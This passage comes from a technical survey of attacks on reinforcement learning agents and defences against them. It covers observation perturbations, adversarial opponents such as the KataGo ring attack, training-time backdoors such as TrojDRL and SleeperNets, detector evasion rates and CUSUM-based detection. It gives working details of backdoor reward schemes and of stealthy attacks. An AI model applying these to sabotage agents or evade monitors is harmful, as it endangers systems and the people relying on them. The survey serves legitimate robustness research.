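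This is the equation for an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the roles changed. The attacker is the agent, its action is the false observation, its reward is the negative of the victim's, and the victim is part of the environment. Solving it exactly would give the maximum damage that any observation attack could do to this victim within the budget, but exact solutions are feasible only for small problems.

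In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), Huan Zhang, Chen and colleagues solved one such problem on a grid. The victim used a lookup table instead of a neural network, and the attacker could misreport the victim's position by one square. The victim easily reached its target when it wasn't attacked, but the attack made it walk into a trap repeatedly. Some of the weakness therefore lies in the policy itself, and a better network would not remove it.

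For larger tasks, the approximate attacker is a network trained with PPO, usually called SA-RL. It outputs a change to the observation, which is then clipped to the budget. Training it doesn't require the victim's gradients, but does require running the victim for many episodes and observing its rewards. SA-RL later became the main baseline for RAT.

The table gives the average returns of PPO victims on simulated robots, including results for PA-AD, a later attack by Yanchao Sun and colleagues. The "largest action change" attack pushes the victim's action as far as possible from its normal one. Robust Sarsa learns its own estimate of $Q$, then aims for actions with low estimated values.

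| Task | Budget | Unattacked | Random noise | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Robust Sarsa made HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, more or less stop, much as the attacker in the junction example keeps the robot braking. SA-RL made them run backwards. The figures for both attacks are the best from a search over many settings, so an attacker with time for only one training run should expect to do somewhat less damage.

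### Choosing a direction for the policy

SA-RL has to set a value for every number in the observation. An observation has 11 numbers in Hopper and 111 in Ant, but 28,224 in Atari games. SA-RL learned almost nothing when Yanchao Sun and colleagues trained it on Atari for as many steps as their own attacker, and a DQN victim in Pong still scored 20 out of 21.

Their solution starts from the fact that a false observation matters only through its effect on the victim's action probabilities. Pong has six of these. PA-AD therefore divides the work between a "director", which learns by reinforcement learning how the probabilities should shift, and an "actor", which computes a perturbation to produce that shift. Given a direction $d$, the actor solves

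$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \|\pi(\hat s) - \pi(s)\| \quad \text{such that } \pi(\hat s) - \pi(s) \text{ points along } d$$

Suppose the victim's probabilities for up, stay and down are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the director chooses to move probability from up to down. With a small budget, the actor might change them to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and with a larger one, to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Yanchao Sun and colleagues prove that there is an optimal attack that always moves the probabilities as far as the budget allows in the chosen direction, so the director doesn't have to learn how far to move them.

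Against a DQN victim, the director chooses a target action, and the actor tries to alter the observation so that the victim's Q-value for that action exceeds the others by as much as possible. This resembles the antagonist attack that Jianwen Sun and colleagues published in 2020, but PA-AD limits the size of each change instead of the number of attacked time steps.

On Pong, PA-AD made a DQN victim lose every point with a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one grey level. A simpler attack, which pushes the victim away from its preferred action, left it with a return of −10 at the same budget, and random noise had no effect. On Road Runner, with a budget of 0.0005, PA-AD cut the victim's return from 46,278 to 0, while the simpler attack cut it to 17,012. Like Huang and colleagues' smallest perturbations, these changes are lost when pixel values are rounded to 8 bits.

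The proof of optimality applies to PA-AD's formulation of the problem and doesn't guarantee that a trained director will find the best attack. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage. PA-AD also needs access to the victim's network. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Zongyuan Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), criticizes white-box attacks more broadly for perturbing all states uniformly, although some are much more vulnerable than others.

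### An attacker with a memory

SA-RL and PA-AD compute each perturbation from the current state. He and colleagues argue that this is a weakness and that each perturbation should take earlier ones into account. In theory, the best attacker needs only the current state if the victim is fixed and reacts only to its current observation. But giving the attacker a memory could still make a good attack easier to learn, or supply information that a few video frames leave out.

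Their attacker, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), reads the last 5, 10 and 20 steps of observations, actions and perturbations through three separate attention windows, and outputs the next perturbation. It learns from 40,000 recorded episodes in which simpler attacks, including FGSM and Lin and colleagues' timed attack, had already perturbed a victim. To pick out the perturbations worth copying, it estimates the advantage $A$ of each one, meaning how much better it worked than was typical in that situation. It then compresses the estimate:

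$$\tilde A = \frac{A}{1 + \lambda |A|}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and one of 50 becomes 0.98, so a few very large overestimates can't dominate training.

He and colleagues report that AAT gains about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks. On Breakout with white-box access, AAT reduced the returns of four victims, each trained with a different algorithm, from between 356 and 427 to between 6 and 8. The best earlier reward-based attack left the DQN victim with 6.4, slightly less than AAT did, and the PPO victim with 34.3. Averaged over the four victims, AAT's lead over the best earlier attack is about 3% of the unattacked return. AAT could add little because the earlier attacks had already eliminated most of that return.

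AAT's advantage is clearer in the black-box setting, where the attacker has no access to the victim's network. In Pong, FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute network left a DQN victim with 18.4 points, while AAT reduced its score to −18.3 and the next-best attack to −13.6. The black-box results for Q*bert are less useful because the average score for every attack and victim is identical to the white-box average, which looks like a copying error.

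Memory seems to help. On Hopper, windows of 5, 10 and 20 steps left the victim with a return of 118, compared with 630 for windows of 2, 4 and 8. But AAT improves on recorded attacks, so it depends heavily on someone first carrying out attacks that work. When it learned only from random, mostly weak attacks on Seaquest, the DQN victim kept 2,326 of its 2,385 points.

These tests also show how much the ranking of attacks depends on the set-up. On Breakout, PA-AD did less damage to the DQN victim than plain FGSM. In Yanchao Sun and colleagues' own Breakout test, which used a different victim and a different kind of budget, PA-AD did more damage than the FGSM-style attack it was compared with.

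### Twenty recordings of safe behaviour

Some attackers can't run the victim before the attack. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give such an attacker 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task to practise in. The victims are agents trained to earn reward while limiting safety violations, such as steps spent speeding or outside a boundary. The attacker tries to increase these violations.

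It prepares three models. A scoring network $\hat c$ learns to give −1 to observations from the safe recordings and +1 to observations from the attacker's own practice agent, so a high score means "unlike safe behaviour". The practice agent's policy $\hat\pi$ stands in for the victim's. A third network $f$ predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. At each step $t$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises

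$$\hat c\big(f(o_t,\, \hat\pi(o_t + \delta))\big)$$

It then shows the victim $o_t + \delta$ and hopes that the victim reacts as the practice agent would.

The attack raised the safety cost more than random noise did in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of them, it also beat attacks that could use the victim's estimates of reward and cost. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, the average number of speeding steps per episode rose from 0.01 to 11.9. The return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so lost return reflects almost none of the harm, as with CopyCAT.

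Recordings of a different agent doing the same task also work: the median cost was 1.03 times that with the victim's own recordings. Publishing safe demonstrations of a task may therefore help attackers target other agents that perform it.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. It left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, compared with none of 20 unattacked runs and none of five with random noise. The attacker changed the numbers that an image encoder passes to the policy, along with the measured speed and turning rate. This required access to the robot's perception software, and fooling the camera from outside would be much harder.

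### Smoother victims and harder training

The first defence follows from a bound that Huan Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020. The most return that the strongest attacker can take from a victim is at most

$$C \cdot \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big), \qquad C = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

where the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. A victim whose action probabilities barely change within the budget can't lose much. The guarantee itself is weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $C$ is about 19,800, but no attack could cost more than 200 anyway. The bound therefore adds nothing unless the attacker can shift the probabilities by less than about 1%. Its practical use is as a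 guide to training. Their smoothed version of PPO adds a penalty, based on the KL divergence, for changing the policy when the observation changes slightly.

The second defence, from 2021, alternates between training the victim and training a learned attacker. It also gives the victim a memory, because a victim facing a fixed attacker must infer the true state from a series of unreliable observations. In the grid example, a planner with a memory almost cancelled the attack's effect. Yanchao Sun and colleagues later used PA-AD as the attacker in this training.

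| Victim's training | HalfCheetah: unattacked | SA-RL | PA-AD | Ant: unattacked | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 7,117 | −660 | −356 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Smoothed | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Against SA-RL, with memory and smoothing | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Against PA-AD | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

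Smoothing reduced the HalfCheetah victim's unattacked return by about half, a larger drop than random noise caused in the undefended victim. Training against an attacker reduced it much less. But on Ant, both of the older defences seemed robust until they were tested against PA-AD, so a defended victim's return under attack is only an upper limit on what it would earn against a better attacker.

The pattern held for AAT on Pong in 2026. A DQN victim with adversarial training scored 17.9 unattacked, 16.1 under FGSM and −10.2 under AAT. Smoothing did little better against AAT, at −8.2. Filtering the input worked better than either. The victim scored 3.0 with a median filter, which blurs the image, and 5.4 with a diffusion model that rebuilds the image. But against Fan and colleagues' attack, one form of smoothing cut the safety cost in a driving task from 96.8 to 0.8. Adversarial training left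 that cost at 65 or more, and in a drone task it made the cost higher than for the undefended victim.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* attributes the loss of return in the absence of an attack to the training process. Ordinary training tends to settle on policies that score well but are easy to attack, while training against the strongest attacker tends to get stuck on policies that are harder to attack but score lower. The paper proposes adjusting the attacker's strength to address this.

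Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust it separately in each state. Their example is a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can hide nearly everything from the victim and the victim can still recover. On a bridge that it has to cross, the same attack makes the task impossible, and the victim learns nothing from failing. They therefore allow only attacks that satisfy

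$$Q_{\text{attacked}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

Each $Q$ here is the return of the best policy for those conditions. If crossing the bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack, $\alpha = 0.3$ means a well-adapted victim must still be able to earn 30.

The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how cautious the victim becomes. Roughly, the victim should switch to a safer action when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions. With $\alpha = 0.3$, giving up 10 points of normal return is worthwhile if it saves more than about 4.3 points in the worst case. In larger tasks, a network estimates the return for each attack size, and the training attacker uses these estimates to choose the size. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, victims kept their normal performance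 and withstood a wider range of attack sizes than victims trained with one fixed size or with random sizes. The limit is only useful for training, since a real attacker has no reason to restrict itself this way.

### What the size limit says about stealth

A limit on each change keeps every number in the observation close to its true value. If the limit is well below the normal sensor noise, a defender who checks one reading at a time will struggle to notice anything, but one who combines readings may do better. Suppose a sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the attacker always adds 0.05. A single reading gives almost no evidence of the shift, but the average error over 100 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so comparing the average with a second, trustworthy sensor would expose it.

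The norm also determines which changes a limit allows. He et al. allow a Euclidean change of 1.5 on Atari. Spread evenly over 28,224 inputs, this changes each by a little over two grey levels, which nobody would see. The same limit would also let the attacker turn two pixels from black to white. A size limit also rules out large changes that look natural, and attacks that replace part of an image with believable content can succeed against victims trained to resist small perturbations.

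He and colleagues ran detectors, which is unusual in this line of work. EPS-AD measures how far an image is from natural ones, and Layer Regression (LR) looks for unusual differences between the layers of a network. They tested each detector on 1,000 altered observations per attack. The table gives detection rates, so a lower number means a stealthier attack.

| Attack | EPS-AD, Pong | EPS-AD, Seaquest | EPS-AD, Q*bert | LR, Pong |
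|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Skip (Kos and Song's selected frames) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Lin and colleagues' timed attack | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| EDGE (Carlini-Wagner on critical steps) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| PA-AD | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| AdvRL-GAN (generative network) | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| TSGE (deceptive target policy) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
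| PIA (observations kept statistically close to normal) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| AAT | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

AAT was much harder to detect than FGSM or PA-AD, but it had the lowest detection rate in only one of the four columns. He et al. conclude that it can effectively evade detection. That conclusion is too strong for an attacker who alters every observation, because even with a much lower detection rate, the chance of being detected would grow over an episode.

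The detection rates are also hard to interpret because they come without false-alarm rates. Both detectors classify each observation separately, so the results don't show whether AAT's linked perturbations are detectable across a sequence of observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues' detector does use sequences, and the attacks it caught included one of the SA-RL type.

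## Attacks without altered observations: hostile opponents and planted triggers

Detectors such as EPS-AD look for signs that someone has altered an observation. An attacker who controls another player in the victim's environment can avoid leaving such signs, because everything the victim sees is real. A perturbation budget can't measure this attack, since there is no perturbation. An attacker who tampers with the victim's training can make it behave well until a particular signal appears, which may be a real object in front of its camera. A perturbation budget misses most of this attack, because the main step, tampering with training, happens before the victim is deployed.

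### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained hostile opponents for two-player contests between simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play (playing against earlier versions of their opponents).

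As with SA-RL, the attacker keeps the victim's policy fixed and trains against it by reinforcement learning. The opponent gets a positive reward at the end of a game if it wins and a negative one if it loses or draws. It only needs to play games against the victim and doesn't need access to the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

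In You Shall Not Pass, the hostile blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one. It lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a sumo game where falling means losing, another hostile opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the same tactic did worse than normal opponents against two other victims.

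Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the wins. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, although they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. A better test blinded the victim by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the hostile blocker, but its losses against the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. The hostile blocker therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, and an operator who removed that information would make the runner lose more often to normal blockers.

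Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the victim's internal activations during games against a normal opponent. Under this model, activations during games against the hostile opponent were extremely improbable, slightly more so than those against a random opponent. A detector could flag such improbable activations, but in the human-shaped sumo game, unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent did. A detector for that game would probably raise many false alarms when the victim faced new opponents.

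Retraining the runner against the hostile blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New attackers trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the original blocker, though they now had to trip the runner physically.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a stronger victim might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

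The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its weights. It searches ahead using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's to predict the replies. It trains against early, weak versions of KataGo first and moves on to stronger ones as it improves.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. A second attacker induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already far beyond human strength, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. Training this attacker took about 14% of the computation used to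 train KataGo.

This attacker loses to human amateurs, so its success comes from a specific weakness in KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, without help from a computer.

The victim's own estimate of its chance of winning gives little warning of this attack. KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often reflected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. A human spectator who knew the attack could see it coming much earlier.

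KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting networks and two other defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training the victim for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

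| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Games won by a new ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with a trick that did not involve a ring. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the victim's computation, beat the nine-round victim in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that training against any fixed attack takes little computation. However, victims learn to resist the versions they have seen, but a new version that looks almost the same to a human still works.

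### Measuring how oddly an opponent behaves

Lying on the floor is legal in You Shall Not Pass, but anyone watching would notice it. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, point out that a single still image can be enough to reveal such an attack. They propose a budget for hostile opponents that limits how often the attacker is in control:

$$\pi_\alpha = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon\,\tilde\pi_\alpha$$

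At each step, the opponent follows its normal policy $\hat\pi_\alpha$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and the hostile policy $\tilde\pi_\alpha$ with probability $\epsilon$. The $L_1$ distance between the distributions of states with and without the attack is provably at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the damage is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. A smaller $\epsilon$ therefore lowers the limits on both how unusual the game can look and how much the victim can lose.

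The guarantees are loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first bound is $198\epsilon$, but this distance can never exceed 2, so the bound is useful only if the attacker controls fewer than about 1% of steps. Liu and colleagues' experiments used values of $\epsilon$ from 0.2 upwards. In a robot sumo game, a hostile opponent restricted to $\epsilon = 0.2$ won as often as an unrestricted one but changed the distribution of states much less. At least some of the strange behaviour in unrestricted attacks is therefore not needed to do the same damage.

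The budget also shows why some detectors for observation attacks would fail. These detectors check whether the environment's rules allow each observation, but a hostile opponent doesn't break those rules. The defender would have to model how opponents normally behave, which is harder in a game where people are free to try new strategies.

### Bystanders

The attacker doesn't have to be the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used neutral agents, which share the victim's environment but take no part in its task. In StarCraft II these are extra units that belong to neither army, and in a driving simulator they are other cars.

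Peng and colleagues train a neutral agent with rewards for outcomes it can observe, such as harm to the victim or delay to its task, rather than with the negative of the victim's reward, which may be private. The result is known only at the end of an episode, so a recurrent network estimates a reward for every step from the neutral agents' observations. The network learns to make these estimates add up to the final result.

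| Task | Victims' success rate, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 1 marine against 1 | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 8 | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed army | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction | 72% | 28% |

The main comparison is between an attack and no attack, so it can't distinguish skilful interference from ordinary obstruction. At the junction, three hostile cars surrounded a single victim, but three badly driven cars might also have caused trouble. A test with neutral agents that moved at random would have helped distinguish the two.

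Peng and colleagues say that the attack is hard to detect and that adding attackers makes it more effective but riskier, though they measured neither the detection rate nor the added risk. In their tests of defences, retraining the victims on one StarCraft map raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a method for training against hostile opponents, kept a single marine's win rate at 82% until the attackers retrained with a different number of agents and reduced it to 38%.

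### Rewards written by a language model

Gleave and colleagues rewarded their opponents only for the final result, which gives little guidance early in training. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write more detailed rewards. In each round, the model wrote four reward functions, and the attacker trained briefly with each. The model then compared the results and based the next four functions on the best one, and four rounds were enough. In sumo, the final reward included points for staying upright, unbalancing the victim and controlling the ring.

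The attacker then trained further with an extra reward at critical states, where a random action by the victim would do unusual damage. To check the choice of states, Jiang and colleagues forced random actions on victims in six tasks. This raised the failure rate by 3 to 6 percentage points at randomly chosen states and by 23 to 35 at critical ones. The language model's rewards raised the attack's success rate by 6 to 18 points over the better of two earlier methods, and the extra reward at critical states added only another 3 to 7.

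In You Shall Not Pass, the full attack succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 51% for Jiang and colleagues' version of Gleave and colleagues' method. But Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for the same method in 2019. The victims or the amount of training may have differed, but in this game the new attack does no better than the original result.

Jiang and colleagues intend the extra reward to favour moves that hardly change what the victim sees but greatly change what it does:

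$$R_{ft} = (-\Delta O + \Delta A)\,(1 - \pi_M)$$

The last factor is 1 at critical states and 0 elsewhere. $\Delta O$ would be the closest equivalent to a perturbation budget for a hostile opponent, but it is defined as the distance between the victim's next observation and a prediction that already accounts for the attacker's move. It therefore rewards moves with predictable effects, which can include a robot lying motionless on the floor. The paper reports no test of whether the moves look normal.

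### Planting a trigger

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) planted backdoors in agents for six Atari games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the newest frame.

During training, the attacker occasionally stamps the patch on a frame. If the agent responds with the action the attacker wants, the attacker changes the reward to +1, and otherwise to −1. The agent learns to associate the patch with that action. A stronger version also overrides the agent's action on these frames, so the agent is certain to experience both outcomes. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, was enough. With the patch present, the agents chose the intended action 99% to 100% of the time.

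In Breakout, backdoored agents lasted an average of 621 to 741 frames before losing a life without the patch, compared with 613 for a normal agent. Once the patch appeared, they lasted 20 to 26 frames, which is under two seconds at the usual 15 decisions per second and about as long as the ball takes to return to the paddle. The patch appeared at a random moment and stayed on, so for much of that time the ball was probably too far away for a mistake to matter. An attacker who waited for the right moment might need to show the patch for far fewer frames.

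### Why fixed rewards can fail

Rewards of +1 and −1 work less reliably outside Atari. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that in some tasks no fixed pair of rewards achieves both of the attacker's aims. Suppose the attacker wants a car to brake when it sees the trigger. Braking leads to a state worth 2 and driving on leads to one worth 8, with a discount factor of 0.9. With a reward of +1 for braking and −1 for driving on, braking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and driving on is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, so the car learns to ignore the trigger. Larger rewards can instead teach an agent to take a slow route that offers more chances to collect the bonus, even when there is no trigger, and its owner may notice.

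SleeperNets cancels the future out of the decision. On a triggered step, the attacker sets the reward to

$$r' = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $a^+$ is the intended action and $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Braking is now worth 1 − 1.8 + 1.8 = 1, and driving on is worth 0 − 7.2 + 7.2 = 0. A second correction, on the step before the trigger appears, keeps the trigger from affecting the value of normal states. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy for the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally, and training may not find the best policy.

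The attacker doesn't know $V$, so after each episode it estimates $V$ from the rewards that followed each step. It alters only observations and rewards, never actions. In six environments, including robot navigation, driving and stock trading, the trigger controlled the agent more reliably than with earlier methods, and the agent's return stayed normal when the trigger was absent. The attack altered less than 0.05% of the training data. TrojDRL needed no more than that on Atari, so the main advance is that the attack works in more kinds of task.

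The adjusted rewards could make the attack easier to notice during training. In the example, the reward for driving on is −7.2 on a triggered step. If the task's rewards normally range from −1 to 1, a simple range check would detect this. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately kept their altered rewards within the normal range.

Later attacks differ mainly in what they alter. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises the trigger and periodically overrides the agent's actions during training, though Rathbun and colleagues consider such overrides unnecessary and easier to detect. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) uses triggers that can be printed on paper and concentrates the altered data on the decisions that matter most, much as Lin and colleagues did when timing their strikes. It reports better results than existing backdoor attacks on a real wheeled robot. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*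 (2025), the attacker changes the weights of a trained network. No training data is altered, so a defender who inspects it will find nothing. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces another class of training-time attack and advises developers to isolate their training systems.

### Normal performance as a measure of stealth

For a backdoor, stealth usually means normal performance when the trigger is absent. Rathbun and colleagues define it as the average difference in value between the backdoored policy $\pi^+$ and a normally trained one, over states of the original task:

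$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,|V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_\pi(s)|\,\big]$$

The attacker wants this to be as close to zero as possible. The measure leaves out episodes with the trigger, which are the only ones where the damage occurs. A backdoor can therefore be perfectly stealthy and do the maximum damage, without the usual trade-off between the two. The trade-off may return when the attacker uses the trigger, because an agent that suddenly repeats one action 99% of the time is easy to spot, but by then a Breakout agent may have less than two seconds left.

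Kiourti and colleagues tried to find the backdoor before the agent was put to use, with methods developed for image classifiers. One looks for training examples that produce unusual activations, but the altered frames were too few to form a separate group. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that always produces the same output. It recovered something close to the real patch when the trigger caused one particular action, but found nothing useful when the trigger caused random actions, which damaged the victim just as quickly.

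Some triggers don't involve a visible patch. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defence that runs while the agent is in use, distinguishes triggers that appear in a single step from those that span several, such as a sequence of four actions. If the trigger is a sequence of legal moves, an opponent can activate it by playing them, without access to the victim's observations.

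## How a victim can notice an attack

A defender who monitors a victim in use has to decide whether oddities in the data are ordinary noise (the null hypothesis, $H_0$) or the result of an attack (the alternative, $H_1$). The defender may raise a false alarm when $H_0$ is true or miss an attack when $H_1$ is true. A higher alarm threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

### Measuring the evidence

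The log-likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation $x$ points to an attack:

$$\ell(x) = \ln \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

Suppose the defender knows the probability of each observation $x$ under attack, $p_1(x)$, and its probability otherwise, $p_0(x)$. If the observations are independent, the defender can add up $\log(p_1(x)/p_0(x))$ over all of them and raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold. No other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks.

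Suppose a sensor's errors follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker adds $\mu$ to each reading. Then $\ell(x) = \mu x - \mu^2/2$, where $x$ is the error in the reading. With $\mu = 2$, an error of 1.8 gives $\ell = 1.6$, so the reading is about five times as likely under attack as without one. An error of 0.4 gives $\ell = -1.2$, so the reading is about three times as likely without an attack.

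The average of $\ell(x)$ over attacked observations is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_1}\left[\ln \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}\right] = \frac{\mu^2}{2}$$

In the Gaussian example, KL divergence is the average evidence that one attacked observation gives the defender, measured in units called nats. A shift of 2 standard deviations gives 2 nats per observation, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations gives 0.045 nats.

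### When the attack could start at any time

A running total of $\ell$ works badly if the attack begins late. With $\mu = 2$, a hundred clean steps lower the total by about 200 nats, and the attack would have to last another hundred steps to cancel that out. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

$$g_t = \max\big(0,\; g_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\big)$$

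The defender raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. In this example, $\mu = 2$, $h = 8$ and the attack begins at step 4.

| Step | Attacked | Error $x_t$ | Evidence $\ell(x_t)$ | Sum $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | No | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | No | −0.7 | −3.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | Yes | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
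| 7 | Yes | 2.6 | 3.2 | 9.6 (alarm) |
| 8 | Yes | 2.4 | 2.8 | 12.4 |

No error reaches 3 standard deviations, so a rule that flags any single error beyond that limit would miss the attack. CUSUM detects it on the fourth attacked step. In theory, the average time to a false alarm is at least $e^h$ steps. For $h = 8$, that is about 3,000 steps, or a little over three minutes at 15 decisions per second.

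The defender usually doesn't know $\mu$. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for detectors of unusual conditions, give a version that accepts any score $e_t$:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $\nu$ is the score's normal average and $k$ is an allowance for harmless variation. CUSUM suits lasting changes better than brief ones, and choosing $k$ amounts to guessing the size of the attack. The detector in the table assumes a shift of 2, and any shift below 1 lowers its sum on average. Random errors can still raise the sum to the threshold. On average, this happens about every 40 steps with a shift of 0.9, but only about every 3,000 steps with a shift of 0.2.

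### Are fewer strikes harder to detect?

An attacker who strikes rarely can leave more evidence than one who strikes often, if each strike is larger. In the Gaussian example, $N$ strikes of size $\mu$ give the defender $N\mu^2/2$ nats of evidence on average, so two strikes of size 3 give 9 nats, while a hundred strikes of size 0.3 give 4.5. Lin and colleagues and Jianwen Sun and colleagues had assumed that an attacker who strikes rarely is harder to catch.

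Evidence of an attack grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so an attacker who cuts the number of strikes by a factor of 50 can make each one only about seven times larger before the total evidence rises. If the strikes stay the same size, fewer of them leave less evidence. Lin and colleagues' timed attack used the same size limit as their uniform attack, so their assumption is reasonable on this point. Jianwen Sun and colleagues didn't report the size of their perturbations, so we can't tell whether theirs is.

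However, the defender doesn't know which steps to examine. The next table gives the chance of detecting each of three attacks in a 400-step episode if the defender accepts false alarms in 1% of clean episodes.

| Attack | Total evidence | Detected if the defender knows which steps | Detected if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 strikes of size 3 | 9 nats | 97% | 28% |
| 100 scattered strikes of size 0.3 | 4.5 nats | 75% | 20% |
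| 400 strikes of size 0.15 | 4.5 nats | 75% | 75% |

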